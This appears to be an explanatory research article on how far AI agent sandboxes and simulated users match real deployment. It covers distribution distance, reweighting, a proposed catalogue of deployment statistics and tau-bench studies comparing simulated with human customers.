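Suppose the shop's catalogue contains two statistics, the share of sessions with a tool error and the share with an urgent customer. Each is 10 per cent in both deployment and the sandbox. The agent handles either problem alone but fails half the time when both occur in the same session.

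| Session | Share in deployment | Share in sandbox | Agent's failure rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tool error and urgent customer | 8% | 1% | 50% |
| Tool error only | 2% | 9% | 0% |
| Urgent customer only | 2% | 9% | 0% |
| Neither | 88% | 81% | 0% |

The overall failure rate is 4 per cent in deployment and 0.5 per cent in the sandbox. Such a difference could easily arise, because an overloaded payment system in deployment might both cause tool errors and put customers in a hurry. If engineers add tool errors to the sandbox at random, regardless of the customer, the two problems will occur together in only 1 per cent of sessions (10 per cent of 10 per cent).

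The difference shows up in a conditional statistic, because 80 per cent of sessions with a tool error have an urgent customer in deployment, compared with 10 per cent in the sandbox. Samples of 500 sessions from each would be enough to see this, since each sample would contain about 50 sessions with tool errors, of which around 40 would have urgent customers in deployment and five in the sandbox. The total variation distance between the two middle columns is 0.14, half the sum of four gaps of 7 percentage points. This is an upper limit on the gap for any outcome that depends only on these two problems, and the actual gap of 0.035 is well below it.

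It is hard to know which combinations to check. Thirty yes-or-no statistics form 435 pairs and 4,060 triples, and matching every pair does not ensure that the triples match. Suppose three problems each occur in half of all sessions. They occur independently in the sandbox, while in deployment each session has either none of them or exactly two. Any two problems then occur together in a quarter of sessions in both environments, but all three occur together in an eighth of sandbox sessions and never in deployment.

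### What a judge's accuracy says about distance

A discriminator can search for such combinations without anyone listing them. Suppose it sees one record at a time and must decide which environment the record came from. Its balanced accuracy is the average of its success rates on real and on simulated records. The best balanced accuracy that any judge can achieve is

(1 + TV) / 2.

This follows from Le Cam's lemma, which *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) applies to detecting machine-written text. The two error rates of any detector add up to at least 1 − TV, and the best detector reaches that minimum. In the shop example, a judge who sees only the two problems does best by answering "deployment" when both or neither are present. This rule is right for 96 per cent of deployment sessions and 18 per cent of sandbox sessions, an average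 of 57 per cent, which matches the formula for a distance of 0.14.

When applied to a particular judge's accuracy, the formula gives only a minimum for the distance. If the judge's balanced accuracy is 75 per cent, the distance is at least 0.5, but if it is 50 per cent, the distance remains unknown because a better judge might still tell the two settings apart. Ben-David and colleagues calculate their restricted distance by training a classifier to distinguish the settings, and their result likewise holds only for the class of classifiers they searched. A weak judge is a particular problem when the agent under test is more perceptive, because the agent may act on a cue the judge missed.

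Many studies instead show a judge one real and one simulated record and ask which is which. The formula for single records does not apply to these pairwise scores. In the shop example, the best judge would get 59.8 per cent of pairs right, guessing when the two sessions look alike. The single-record formula would convert that score to a distance of 0.20 instead of 0.14. The best pairwise score can lie anywhere between (1 + TV)/2 and ½ + TV − TV²/2. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) gives the upper limit and a case that reaches it.

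The link is weaker still when the judge is asked which record seems more realistic. If half the simulated transcripts are tidier than any real one, the other half are messier, and the judge always picks the tidier of a pair, the simulated transcripts win 50 per cent of the time. A judge who could not tell them apart would produce the same rate, even though the distance between the real and simulated transcripts is 1.

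Judges who see many records at once can instead be too sensitive. In a batch of 100 sessions, both problems occur together in about eight sessions if the batch comes from deployment and about one if it comes from the sandbox. A judge who answers "deployment" whenever there are at least four such sessions will be right about 97 per cent of the time. Chakraborty and colleagues show that any difference, however small, becomes detectable with enough independent records. The bound on the average result depends on the distance between single records, so a judge can score highly on batches even when the results are nearly equal.

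### An assumption that would be enough

Matching statistics guarantee equal average results if the agent's outcome depends on the environment only through the catalogued statistics and the joint distribution of those statistics is the same in both environments. Let z be the full set of statistics for a session and g(z) the agent's average score in sessions with those values. The first condition makes g the same function in both environments. The overall average is the sum of g(z) × P(z), so equal joint distributions give equal averages. For scores between 0 and 1, if the joint distributions differ by a total variation distance of 0.05, the averages differ by at most 0.05.

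Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, give a formal version of the first condition, which they call S-admissibility. They ask when researchers can apply the results of an experiment in one population to another. Among people with the same z who receive the same treatment, the outcome must be independent of whatever distinguishes the two populations. If this holds for characteristics fixed before the treatment, the distributions do not even have to match, because the researcher can reweight the results:

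P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ<sub>z</sub> P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z).

The star marks the new population, and do(x) means that the experimenter imposes treatment x, which for the shop is the choice of agent. Multiplying the 50 per cent failure rate by the 8 per cent of deployment sessions that have both problems gives the correct 4 per cent, even though the average failure rate in the sandbox is only 0.5 per cent. In practice the estimate would be rough, because only about five of 500 sandbox sessions would have both problems. If the agent failed in two of those five, the 95 per cent interval for its failure rate in such sessions would run from 5 to 85 per cent, and the deployment estimate would run from 0.4 to 6.8 per cent. Engineers could narrow that range by deliberately creating more sessions with both problems.

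We cannot tell from the statistics alone whether the first condition holds. Pearl and Bareinboim imagine a trial in Los Angeles whose results doctors want to use in New York. If the treatment works differently at different ages and New Yorkers are older, the doctors should reweight the results by age. But suppose the researchers didn't record age, only language skills, which reflect age but have no effect on the treatment. The cities might differ in language skills because New Yorkers acquire them younger, in which case no correction is needed, or because the age distributions differ, in which case some correction may be. The same data fit both explanations, which is why Pearl and Bareinboim call transportability "a causal, not statistical notion". The shop would have the same trouble with message length. Real customers might write shorter messages than simulated ones because they type on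 phones, which may be harmless, or because they are in a hurry, and the agent handles hurried customers badly.

Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins*, reach a similar conclusion about simulators that predict how a patient or a machine will respond to different actions. Even unlimited records of past cases cannot show that such a simulator is right without further assumptions, because nobody observes what would have happened under the actions not taken. The records can still prove it wrong. Suppose the shop's staff offered a replacement in 70 per cent of complaints, and 10 per cent of those customers complained again. If the staff had always offered one, the rate of repeat complaints would have been at least 7 per cent, if none of the remaining customers complained again, and at most 37 per cent, if all of them did. The records therefore rule out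 a simulator that predicts 50 per cent, but they cannot settle whether one that predicts 10 per cent or one that predicts 20 per cent is right.

Researchers can conclude more if they assume that the records contain everything that influenced both the choice of action and the outcome. This assumption is doubtful for doctors, who see the patient as well as the chart, but more plausible for an AI agent, whose logs can include every word the model received. Even so, these logs provide little evidence about actions the agent never took.

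### A new system changes what it meets

The bound compares two environments that contain the same agent. Before a release, however, the available deployment records come from an earlier system. Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable User Simulation*, write the probability of a conversation τ as a product over its turns:

P<sup>π</sup>(τ) = Π<sub>t</sub> P(u<sub>t</sub> | h<sub>t−1</sub>) × π(a<sub>t</sub> | h<sub>t−1</sub>, u<sub>t</sub>).

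The first factor is the chance that a user writes u<sub>t</sub> given the conversation so far, h<sub>t−1</sub>. The second is the chance that the agent replies with a<sub>t</sub>. A new agent changes the second factor and with it the distribution of whole conversations, even if users keep the same habits. A simulated user should therefore reproduce the first factor, but a simulator can match the old conversations without doing so.

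Tennenholtz and colleagues give an example in which an agent recommends one of two products. Customers buy the good one 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent. The old agent recommended each equally often, so half the logged conversations ended in a purchase. Developers label each conversation with its outcome, train a simulated user on the labelled logs, and tell it in half of the test runs to be a customer who buys. A new agent that always recommends the good product would sell to 80 per cent of real customers, but it scores 50 per cent in the simulation. The researchers propose giving simulated users only traits fixed before the conversation, such as low patience, or moods that depend only on what has been said so far. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) argues for testing directly whether simulated users support reliable comparisons between agents,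 as well as checking that they behave like real users.

Errors in simulating how users respond also change which situations arise later. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) therefore splits the gap between real and simulated value into response error, where the same action in the same situation has a different payoff in the simulator than in reality, and state-displacement error, where the simulator reaches situations at the wrong rates. The upper limit on state-displacement error grows with every step.

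Users' habits can change too. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024) studied people using one of two OpenAI image generators, DALL-E 2 or the stronger DALL-E 3. To isolate the gain from the model itself, the researchers ran prompts written for DALL-E 2 through DALL-E 3. They then compared the results with those from prompts written by DALL-E 3 users. The change in users' prompts accounted for a substantial share of the total improvement, so a test that replayed old prompts would have understated that improvement.

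*Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) describes such feedback in the system that chose advertisements for Microsoft's search engine, Bing. The choice of advertisements affects whether users come back, how much advertisers bid and what data later models learn from. Replaying old advertising data therefore has the same flaw as market replay. Replay does work for an image classifier, because a photograph stays the same whatever label the classifier gives it.

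Their alternative is to randomise some of the system's choices and reweight the results. Each logged case gets the weight

w = P\*(action) / P(action),

the probability of the logged action under the new system divided by its probability under the old one. If the shop's old agent asked for a photograph at random in 20 per cent of broken-lamp chats and the new one would ask in 60 per cent, the chats with a photograph count three times and the others count half. If the old agent never asked, no weighting can supply the missing chats.

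Bottou and colleagues tested the method on 22 million pages of search results over five weeks. They randomly varied the minimum score that an advertisement needed for a prominent position, and used the data to predict the effect of lowering it by about 18 per cent. The predictions agreed closely with measurements on separate traffic where the score was lowered, though they became much more uncertain outside the range of scores tried. The test deliberately left out any reaction by users or advertisers. It randomised by page view, so the same person could see both versions. Bottou and colleagues therefore advise tracking other measures, such as the relevance of advertisements, for signs that users or advertisers are starting to react. The furniture shop would need similar checks after release, such as counting how many customers report broken lamps.

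## What could a catalogue of AI deployment statistics contain?

As of December 2026, no one has published a catalogue of this kind for AI agents. Developers, universities and cloud companies have published many of the numbers that could go into one, but in separate studies written for other purposes. The published statistics most similar to the market modellers' lists describe the load on the servers that run language models. They cover the timing and length of requests, but include little about what happens in a session or whether the agent succeeds.

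A catalogue should include any condition likely to change an agent's success rate, such as slow tools or impatient users. It can leave out differences that don't affect the agent's behaviour.

### Where the numbers come from

*WildChat* is a widely used public collection of real chats. To build it, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to two chatbots, running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to anyone who agreed to have their conversations collected and released, with no account needed. Between April 2023 and May 2024 they gathered just over a million conversations from about 205,000 internet addresses. Before release, they used software to remove names, phone numbers and other personal details, and replaced each address with a code that still links conversations from the same address. The average conversation has 2.5 exchanges, and 3.7 per cent have more than ten.

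*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest equivalent for agents. It contains sessions from programmers who use coding agents on public projects and have chosen to publish their logs. By September 2026 it held almost 18,000 sessions, with 229,000 user prompts and two million tool calls. About 69 per cent of the sessions come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

Developers hold far more data but mostly publish summaries. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on Claude Code sessions and about a million tool calls from the company's API, which lets other companies' software use its models. Microsoft's *It's About Time* (Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sorts 37.5 million conversations with the Copilot chatbot by topic and purpose. Software did the sorting, and no researcher read the conversations.

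Server logs are larger still. Nixon, Durbin and colleagues (2026), in *A Year in LLM Serving*, released a year of records from one hosting platform, covering 6.1 billion requests to more than 9,000 models. Each record gives the time, the model, a code for the user and the number of input and output tokens (words or parts of words), but none of the text.

### A candidate catalogue

The entries below are a proposal, and nobody has tested them as a set.

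| Statistic | Real data that could supply it | How a sandbox would measure it | Likely mismatch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks: share of each type | WildChat, SWE-chat, developers' usage studies | Sort the test tasks with the same classifier | Too many tasks with a single checkable answer |
| Tasks: difficulty | Ratings of logged tasks | Rate the test tasks in the same way | Easy requests missing |
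| Users: message length | WildChat, SWE-chat | Count tokens in simulated users' messages | Too uniform, with few very short or very long messages |
| Users: messages per session | WildChat, SWE-chat | Count them, leaving out automatic messages | A cap on turns removes the longest sessions |
| Users: corrections and rejections | SWE-chat | Apply the same classifier to simulated users | Users state everything at the start and rarely object |
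| Users: abandonment | Developers' private logs | Share of sessions that the simulated user leaves | Users stay to the end |
| Environment: number and size of files and records | The customer's own systems | Count them in the copy | A small, tidy copy |
| Environment: stale, ambiguous or contradictory data | An audit of the customer's systems | Audit the copy in the same way | Everything is current and consistent |
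| Tools: errors and incomplete answers | Logs of live tools | Log every call | No errors, or errors at random |
| Tools: delay | Logs of live tools | Time every call | Copies respond at once |
| Tools: permissions and approvals | Developers' usage studies | Share of actions that need approval | Everything allowed |
| Trajectories: steps, tool calls and retries | SWE-chat, other agent logs | Count them per request | Tasks end sooner |
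| Trajectories: working and idle time | Developers' session logs | Time each turn and each pause | No long pauses |
| Trajectories: human interruptions | SWE-chat, developers' usage studies | Let the simulated user interrupt | The user speaks only when the agent has finished |
| Time: hour, weekday and season | Developers' usage studies, server logs | Compare the task mix by time slot | The same mix at all times |
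| Dependence between any of these | Complete session records | Cross-tabulate | Each condition set independently |

The trajectory entries depend on the agent as well as its environment, so comparing them between the sandbox and deployment is fair only if the same agent worked in both. Corrections also depend on the agent, because users correct an agent more often when it makes more mistakes.

### Filling in the entries

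Task mixes differ so much between products that one average would be of little use. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026) finds that almost 60 per cent of prompts to Microsoft's workplace assistant are requests for information or for refining existing content, while little more than 2 per cent are informal chat and entertainment. By mid-2025, 73 per cent of ChatGPT messages had nothing to do with work, according to an OpenAI study that Costa-Gomes and colleagues summarise. On Anthropic's API, software engineering accounts for nearly half of tool calls. Even a sandbox for coding agents can have the wrong mix of tasks. The most common specific request in SWE-chat is to explain existing code (18 per cent), ahead of writing new code (12 per cent), whereas many benchmarks consist only of requests for finished code.

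Baumann and colleagues found that programmers in SWE-chat corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in about 46 per cent of turns, and interrupted it in another 4.5 per cent. (A turn runs from the user's message to the end of the agent's response.) *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), a test whose simulated user draws on SWE-chat, averages about seven user messages per trial, compared with about 13 per session in SWE-chat. The gap need not be a fault, because the tasks differ, but a catalogue would reveal such gaps.

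User messages are hard to count because the agent's harness writes some of the messages labelled as the user's, such as reminders and scheduled wake-up calls. *TraceDance* (2026) separated these from the messages people wrote in real sessions. People wrote 75 per cent of the messages labelled as the user's in Claude Code, but only 31 per cent in OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. OpenClaw sessions averaged 10.7 messages labelled as the user's, of which people wrote 3.3.

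Figures on the state of the environment are the hardest to find, although experiments show how much it can matter. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) started from computer tasks that an agent had already solved. The researchers then changed the environment so that an unstated assumption behind the solution, such as that the agent could write to a certain folder, was no longer true. They kept the instructions and grading the same and checked that the task was still solvable. Across seven models, the average success rate fell from 84 to 53 per cent on one set of tasks, from 64 to 38 on another and from 56 to 40 on a third. The researchers chose changes that would defeat a working strategy, so these results do not estimate the loss in ordinary use. Estimating that loss would require knowing how often real systems break the same assumptions.

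A catalogue should record whether the agent or its environment caused each tool error. In *BankerToolBench* (2026), a sandbox of investment-banking tasks, 11 per cent of terminal commands failed, along with 5.2 per cent of calls to a tool that fetches company filings and 0.3 per cent of file operations. The agent caused many of these failures, for example by writing faulty code or using a wrong identifier. In other sandboxes, the environment introduces failures. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) describes one that gives each tool a random chance of failing and another that connects to live servers, with their real usage limits and mismatched data formats. Random failures can occur at the right overall rate without reproducing a link such as the one between tool errors and urgent customers.

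*Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (2026) proposes also tracking the partial response rate, the share of tool calls that return valid-looking but incomplete data. If 30 of the shop's 1,000 order look-ups omit the delivery date, the rate is 3 per cent. With no error message to alert it, the agent may then calculate the return period wrongly, and the log will show no error. The framework also checks whether the agent's decisions get worse when its tools are slow.

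Human oversight varies with the user's experience and the difficulty of the task. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it act without any approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. People had some involvement in 87 per cent of API tool calls for the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent for complex ones, so a sandbox with one approval rate for every task would supervise the hard ones too closely. A Claude model classified the calls, and Anthropic's checks found that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

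Both the load and the content vary with time. Costa-Gomes and colleagues found that work and careers became Copilot's top topic on desktop computers between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m. Programming was more common than games on weekdays and less common at weekends, and some school subjects declined over the summer. They report ranks instead of shares, so their results can show that a sandbox has the wrong pattern but can't be used to set the right proportions. Sessions also contain long gaps. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) examined a day of records from three deployed agents and found that sessions spent far more time idle than working. The agent's memory of the task had to be preserved during these pauses, which a sandbox doesn't test if it runs each task without a break.

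Little has been published on how deployment variables depend on one another, and most of it covers only pairs of variables. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), a study of WildChat, finds that conversations average 1.08 turns for image creation and 1.35 for translation, and are longer on topics that need refinement. In *ServeGen*, Xiang, Li and colleagues (2025) analysed 3.5 billion requests to Alibaba's models and found only a weak correlation between input and output lengths, weaker than an earlier study had reported.

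### Which statistics recur?

The records of AI use so far cover only about three years, which is too short to show that any deployment statistic is as permanent as the stylised facts of finance. Researchers can still check which deployment statistics recur across products, models and months.

The best candidates are the shapes of distributions, such as the long upper tails that lengths and durations have almost everywhere. User messages in WildChat average 296 tokens with a standard deviation of 1,609, and Xiang and colleagues fitted input lengths for general-purpose models with a mixture of two long-tailed distributions. *TraceLab* (2026), a study of coding agents, reports an average of just over nine requests per session, but 137 at the 99th percentile. In Claude Code, the median turn lasts about 45 seconds by Anthropic's figures, and the 99.9th percentile peaked at more than 45 minutes.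 The corresponding figures for SWE-chat are 20 seconds and 55 minutes.

Requests also tend to arrive in bursts and to follow a daily cycle. Both patterns appear in Alibaba's data and in the year of records that Nixon and colleagues released. Like other stylised facts, both have exceptions. Requests to Alibaba's role-playing model did not arrive in bursts. *FineServe* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports no pronounced daily cycle in 1.5 billion requests to a marketplace of models, and attributes this to the marketplace's worldwide customers.

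One ratio is more stable than might be expected. Dividing the published averages gives these figures:

| Sessions | User messages per session | Tool calls per session | Tool calls per user message |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-chat | 13 | 111 | 8.7 |
| *TraceLab* | More than 9 | About 100 | 11 |
| *TraceDance*, Claude Code | 5.8 | 52 | 9.0 |
| *TraceDance*, OpenClaw | 3.3 | 22 | 6.7 |

Session length varies by a factor of two or more between the three sets of coding sessions, but in all three each user message leads to about 9 to 11 tool calls. The sets all date from 2026, and at least two consist mainly or entirely of Claude Code sessions, so this ratio may be specific to one generation of products.

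Levels and proportions change much faster. The Copilot and WildChat rows below come from *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026), which compared WildChat with an earlier version of Microsoft's chatbot.

| Statistic | Period | Start | End |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In-depth information gathering, Bing Copilot | April–September 2024 | 12.7% | 19.2% |
| In-depth information gathering, WildChat | March 2023–August 2024 | 22.7% | 11.3% |
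| Median output per request, hosting platform | April 2025–April 2026 | A few hundred tokens | Under 100 tokens |
| 99.9th percentile of turn length, Claude Code | October 2025–January 2026 | Under 25 minutes | Over 45 minutes |
| Sessions where the agent wrote over 99% of the code kept, SWE-chat | February–September 2026 | Under 20% | Over 50% |

The first two rows move in opposite directions, so even the trend does not carry over from one product to another, although the share of text generation rose in both. Studies of a single product can disagree too. Anthropic reports that Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it, but in SWE-chat's Claude Code sessions the agent asked in about 3 per cent of turns and users interrupted in 3.5 to 5.2 per cent. The two studies cover different users and months.

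Much of the drift seems to come from changes in who is using a product. Hicke and Tomlinson followed about 12,000 Copilot users over six months and found that individuals changed little. The changes in the whole population were about three times as large, because people who joined later behaved differently from the start, and the differences between occasional and frequent users were about ten times as large. Similarly, in Alibaba's data, a few large clients caused most of the irregular shifts in traffic, while most clients were stable. A catalogue with separate figures for each kind of user might therefore stay accurate longer than one of overall averages, and developers could reweight it as the mix of users changed.

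The distinction between shapes and levels limits the analogy with finance. Market modellers also expect levels to change, and can retune a simulator for each day. But a shop's sandbox could have long-tailed sessions and a realistic weekly cycle and still contain a tenth as many dishonest customers as the real shop. The rate of wrongful refunds depends on such proportions. Shapes are the statistics most likely to recur, but they are weak evidence about that rate, while the more informative levels must be dated and regularly remeasured.

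### What the published records leave out

People who volunteer their data are not typical users. Among users active on ten days or fewer, creative writing made up 3.5 per cent of Copilot conversations and 21.6 per cent of WildChat conversations. WildChat conversations resemble those of Copilot's most frequent users more than those of its occasional ones, but differ noticeably from both. Later additions to WildChat also contain many near-identical prompts that look automated, so Hicke and Tomlinson excluded everything after August 2024 from their main analysis. They could not release the Copilot conversations, so outsiders can check only the WildChat half of the comparison.

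Failures are especially likely to be missing from deployment statistics. SWE-chat includes a session only if the programmer saves some of the resulting work, so it may omit sessions abandoned in frustration. The recorded sessions have an average success rating of 73 out of 100. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if 20 per cent of all sessions were abandoned and left out, and each deserved a zero, the true average would be 59. A sandbox that matched the published average would then be easier than real use.

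Researchers who reuse a dataset often filter it again. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) began with WildChat's million conversations, kept the 478,000 in English, and removed those that the chatbot refused immediately or that carried labels such as adversarial or explicit. That suits a study of ordinary failures, but a developer testing safeguards needs the removed conversations. There are many of these, since Zhao and colleagues' two filters flagged more than 10 per cent of WildChat's user messages as toxic.

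To protect customers' privacy, Anthropic also excludes groups of actions that too few customers perform, which hides rare uses, including some that could be dangerous. Its researchers could not read the underlying records to check the classifications. They also could not reliably link separate API requests into sessions, or tell real actions from tests. Many of the riskiest actions they found were probably safety evaluations, so some of the apparent deployment data may come from sandboxes.

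Removing the text solves most of the privacy problem but leaves too little information for many of the catalogue's entries. *TraceLab* replaces messages with character counts. Nixon and colleagues had to guess which requests belonged to the same conversation. They did this by looking for an earlier request from the same user whose input and output would fit inside the next input. In their data, about half of repeat requests from a user to the same model arrived within a tenth of a second of the previous one, which means that many of the "users" must be programs.

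Some statistics are unreliable even when researchers have the full text. Hicke and Tomlinson had two people judge whether each conversation in a sample from WildChat had achieved the user's aim. The two agreed on only 62 per cent of the sample, and the language model used to label the full data agreed with each of them even less often. A catalogue would have to specify the classifier and its instructions, because different labelling could create or hide a mismatch between the sandbox and deployment.

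In *Sandboxes and Testbeds*, the Cooperative AI Foundation invites funding proposals for environments in which many AI agents interact over long periods with realistic tools, memory and economic limits. The environments should be "externally valid", meaning that researchers can state the deployment conditions under which a simulation's conclusions should and should not be trusted. The foundation also invites methods that use data from real deployments to design these environments and evaluate their validity. The call does not specify which statistics to compare or how closely they must match. It concerns groups of agents acting for different people, so a catalogue that met its aims would need statistics on how agents deal with one another, which studies of one person using one assistant cannot supply.

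## How closely do simulated users and agent societies match real ones?

Researchers have compared one part of the sandbox, the simulated user, with real people in some detail. Two studies from 2026 gave people and language models the same customer-service tasks and the same AI agent to talk to. The studies then compared the conversations and how often the agent succeeded. Both used tau-bench, a test released by Yao and colleagues in 2024 that works much like the furniture shop's sandbox.

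tau-bench has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. In one brief, the customer wants to exchange a keyboard for a similar one with clicky switches and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home, but only the thermostat if no suitable keyboard exists. At the end, a program awards 1 if the database of orders or bookings is exactly as it should be and the agent has given the customer any information the task requires. Otherwise it awards 0.

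### The User-Sim Index

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced the simulated customer with 451 people living in the United States. Three separate groups worked through all 165 tasks, always with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The researchers then had 31 language models play the same customers and scored each model with their User-Sim Index.

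The index is the plain average of six components, each on a scale from 0 to 100. Four describe the conversation: communication style, how much information the customer gives and when, how the customer expresses doubt and asks questions, and how the customer reacts when things go wrong. Software counts the relevant features with word lists and text patterns. It compares the simulator's average M for each feature with the human average H:

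Dice = 100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H).

When GPT-4o played the customer, 49.0 per cent of its messages contained a polite expression such as "please" or "thanks", compared with 15.3 per cent of people's messages, for a score of 47.6. Only 1.0 per cent of its messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0 per cent of people's, for a score of 6.7.

The fifth component compares outcomes. The researchers sort the tasks into five bins by difficulty and calculate the expected calibration error,

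ECE = Σ<sub>b</sub> (share of tasks in bin b) × |simulated success rate − human success rate|.

Suppose half the tasks are easy and half hard. The agent succeeds in 90 per cent of the easy tasks and 20 per cent of the hard ones with simulated users, and in 80 and 30 per cent with people. Both averages are 55 per cent, but the ECE is 0.1, because errors in opposite directions do not cancel. The component is 100 × (1 − ECE). The last component measures how closely the model's ratings of the agent match the ratings people gave in a survey after each conversation.

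For DeepSeek-V3.1, the best simulator, the index is (45.1 + 86.6 + 74.5 + 87.6 + 88.1 + 74.3)/6 = 76.0. The table compares it with some of the others:

| Customer played by | Style | Information | Doubt and questions | Reaction to errors | Ratings | ECE | Index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People (one group against another) | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 97.4 | 0.081 | 92.7 |
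| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 74.3 | 0.119 | 76.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 51.6 | 88.9 | 68.2 | 76.9 | 73.7 | 0.111 | 74.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 77.4 | 73.3 | 88.1 | 72.1 | 0.172 | 73.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.1 | 67.1 | 48.9 | 45.3 | 75.1 | 0.101 | 61.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.4 | 71.2 | 50.8 | 48.9 | 72.7 | 0.081 | 60.3 |
| HumanLM-opinion | 30.1 | 19.5 | 38.5 | 50.7 | 61.6 | 0.192 | 46.9 |

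The human row is the baseline for noise, and every simulator scores well below it, with the largest gap on style. Stronger models are not reliably better at playing customers. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 13 points below the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash. Four models trained specifically to imitate people score between 46.9 and 67.2.

How closely a simulated user's behaviour resembles a human's can be a poor guide to whether it produces human-like outcomes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has one of the least human styles of the 31 models, but the agent's success rates with it differ from those with human users only about as much as they differ between human groups. GPT-5.1 scores best for reacting to errors but has one of the larger outcome errors. Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend reporting behaviour, outcomes and ratings separately as well as in a combined score.

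The four behavioural components also compare averages, so they can miss a lack of variety among simulated users. Suppose half of a shop's customers give up after two messages and half after ten, and the agent needs five messages to solve the problem. A simulator whose customers all give up after six has the right average and would score 100 on that feature, but the agent would lose none of the simulated customers and half of the real ones.

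### Easier customers and kinder ratings

The agent succeeded in 63.6 per cent of conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8 per cent with the most favourable ones. A developer who relied on the highest figure would expect about 22 failures in every 100 conversations with people, when the actual number would be about 36.

Zhou and colleagues say that the simulators put the agent in "easy mode". In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the human participant typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273", and needed eight messages to complete the return. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences, volunteered that it did not remember the order number, and needed three messages. In another task, the agent pulled up the wrong booking. The human repeated "Wrong reservation",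 while GPT-4o apologised and suggested something else to try.

Such cooperation plausibly raises the success rate, but the study doesn't isolate its effect. The four specially trained simulators produced lower success rates than human users did, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the models' trouble following complicated briefs. A simulator can therefore make the agent's job harder without being more realistic.

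The researchers also tried to fix the problem by prompting. On 50 tasks, they told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and show frustration after errors. The share of polite messages fell from 44 to 28 per cent, closer to the human 11 per cent. But the share expressing uncertainty rose from 7 to 13 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for people, and the share containing a long dash rose from 59 to 73 per cent, compared with 1.7 per cent for people. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 and the ECE rose from 0.18 to 0.29. The researchers tested a single prompt on one model, so a better prompt may exist.

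In the surveys, simulated customers generally rated the agent more favourably than people did. GPT-5.1, which the researchers examined most closely, rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher on a three-point scale and its own willingness to use the agent again 0.83 points higher on a five-point scale. But it was slightly harsher than people in judging whether the agent had completed the task, even though the paper's summary describes simulated feedback as uniformly more positive.

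The automatic grader agreed with people even less. Participants considered the task a success in 70.6 per cent of the conversations that the grader failed, and a failure or only a partial success in 33 per cent of those it passed. Some of this disagreement is legitimate. If an agent gives a refund that the policy forbids, the customer will be pleased, but the grader is right to fail the agent. Known errors in tau-bench's tasks and answers may account for more of the disagreement. A shop's sandbox can therefore have realistic simulated customers and still not measure what the shop's real customers care about.

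### Errors in both directions

For *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They first tested how much the choice of simulator affects results, using GPT-4o as the agent on all 115 retail tasks. The agent's success rate was 67.0 per cent when Claude Sonnet 3.7 simulated the customer, 67.8 with GPT-4o, 71.3 with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer could therefore raise an agent's score by almost nine percentage points by changing only the simulated customer.

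For the comparison with people, the researchers ran each task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, and chose three tasks at each possible success rate: 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 per cent. Each participant did four of these 18 tasks. With participants in the United States, the agent succeeded 45.2 per cent of the time, and the ECE was 15.1 percentage points. The simulated success rate was too low for the hardest tasks (0 per cent, against 30.8 per cent with people) and too high for the tasks at 60 per cent, where the rate with people was 39.0 per cent.

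The agent also served some groups worse than others. It succeeded in 50.6 per cent of tasks with white Americans who mostly use Standard American English and 39.4 per cent with Black Americans who mostly use African American Vernacular English. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and the difficulty of the tasks. Because they recruited by race and dialect together, the study cannot separate the two. Among participants aged 18 to 34, the only age group recruited in every country, the results were:

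| Participants aged 18–34 | Success rate | ECE, percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 |

These calibration errors are less precise than they look, because each group had about 40 participants, and so about 160 conversations, spread over six levels of difficulty. If the true success rates with simulated and real users were identical, sampling error would still produce an ECE of four to five points. All the errors in the table are well above that, but the differences between groups are less certain.

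The conversation statistics in *Lost in Simulation* show that a short catalogue might catch little. Simulated conversations averaged 16.2 turns, 7.9 actions by the agent and 13.4 words per customer message, all within the range of the human groups. Questions and polite expressions, however, each appeared about twice as often in simulated messages as in human ones. But these statistics barely distinguished the two American groups, whose success rates differed by 11 points. Their conversations were nearly the same length, and 19.1 and 19.7 per cent of their messages were polite.

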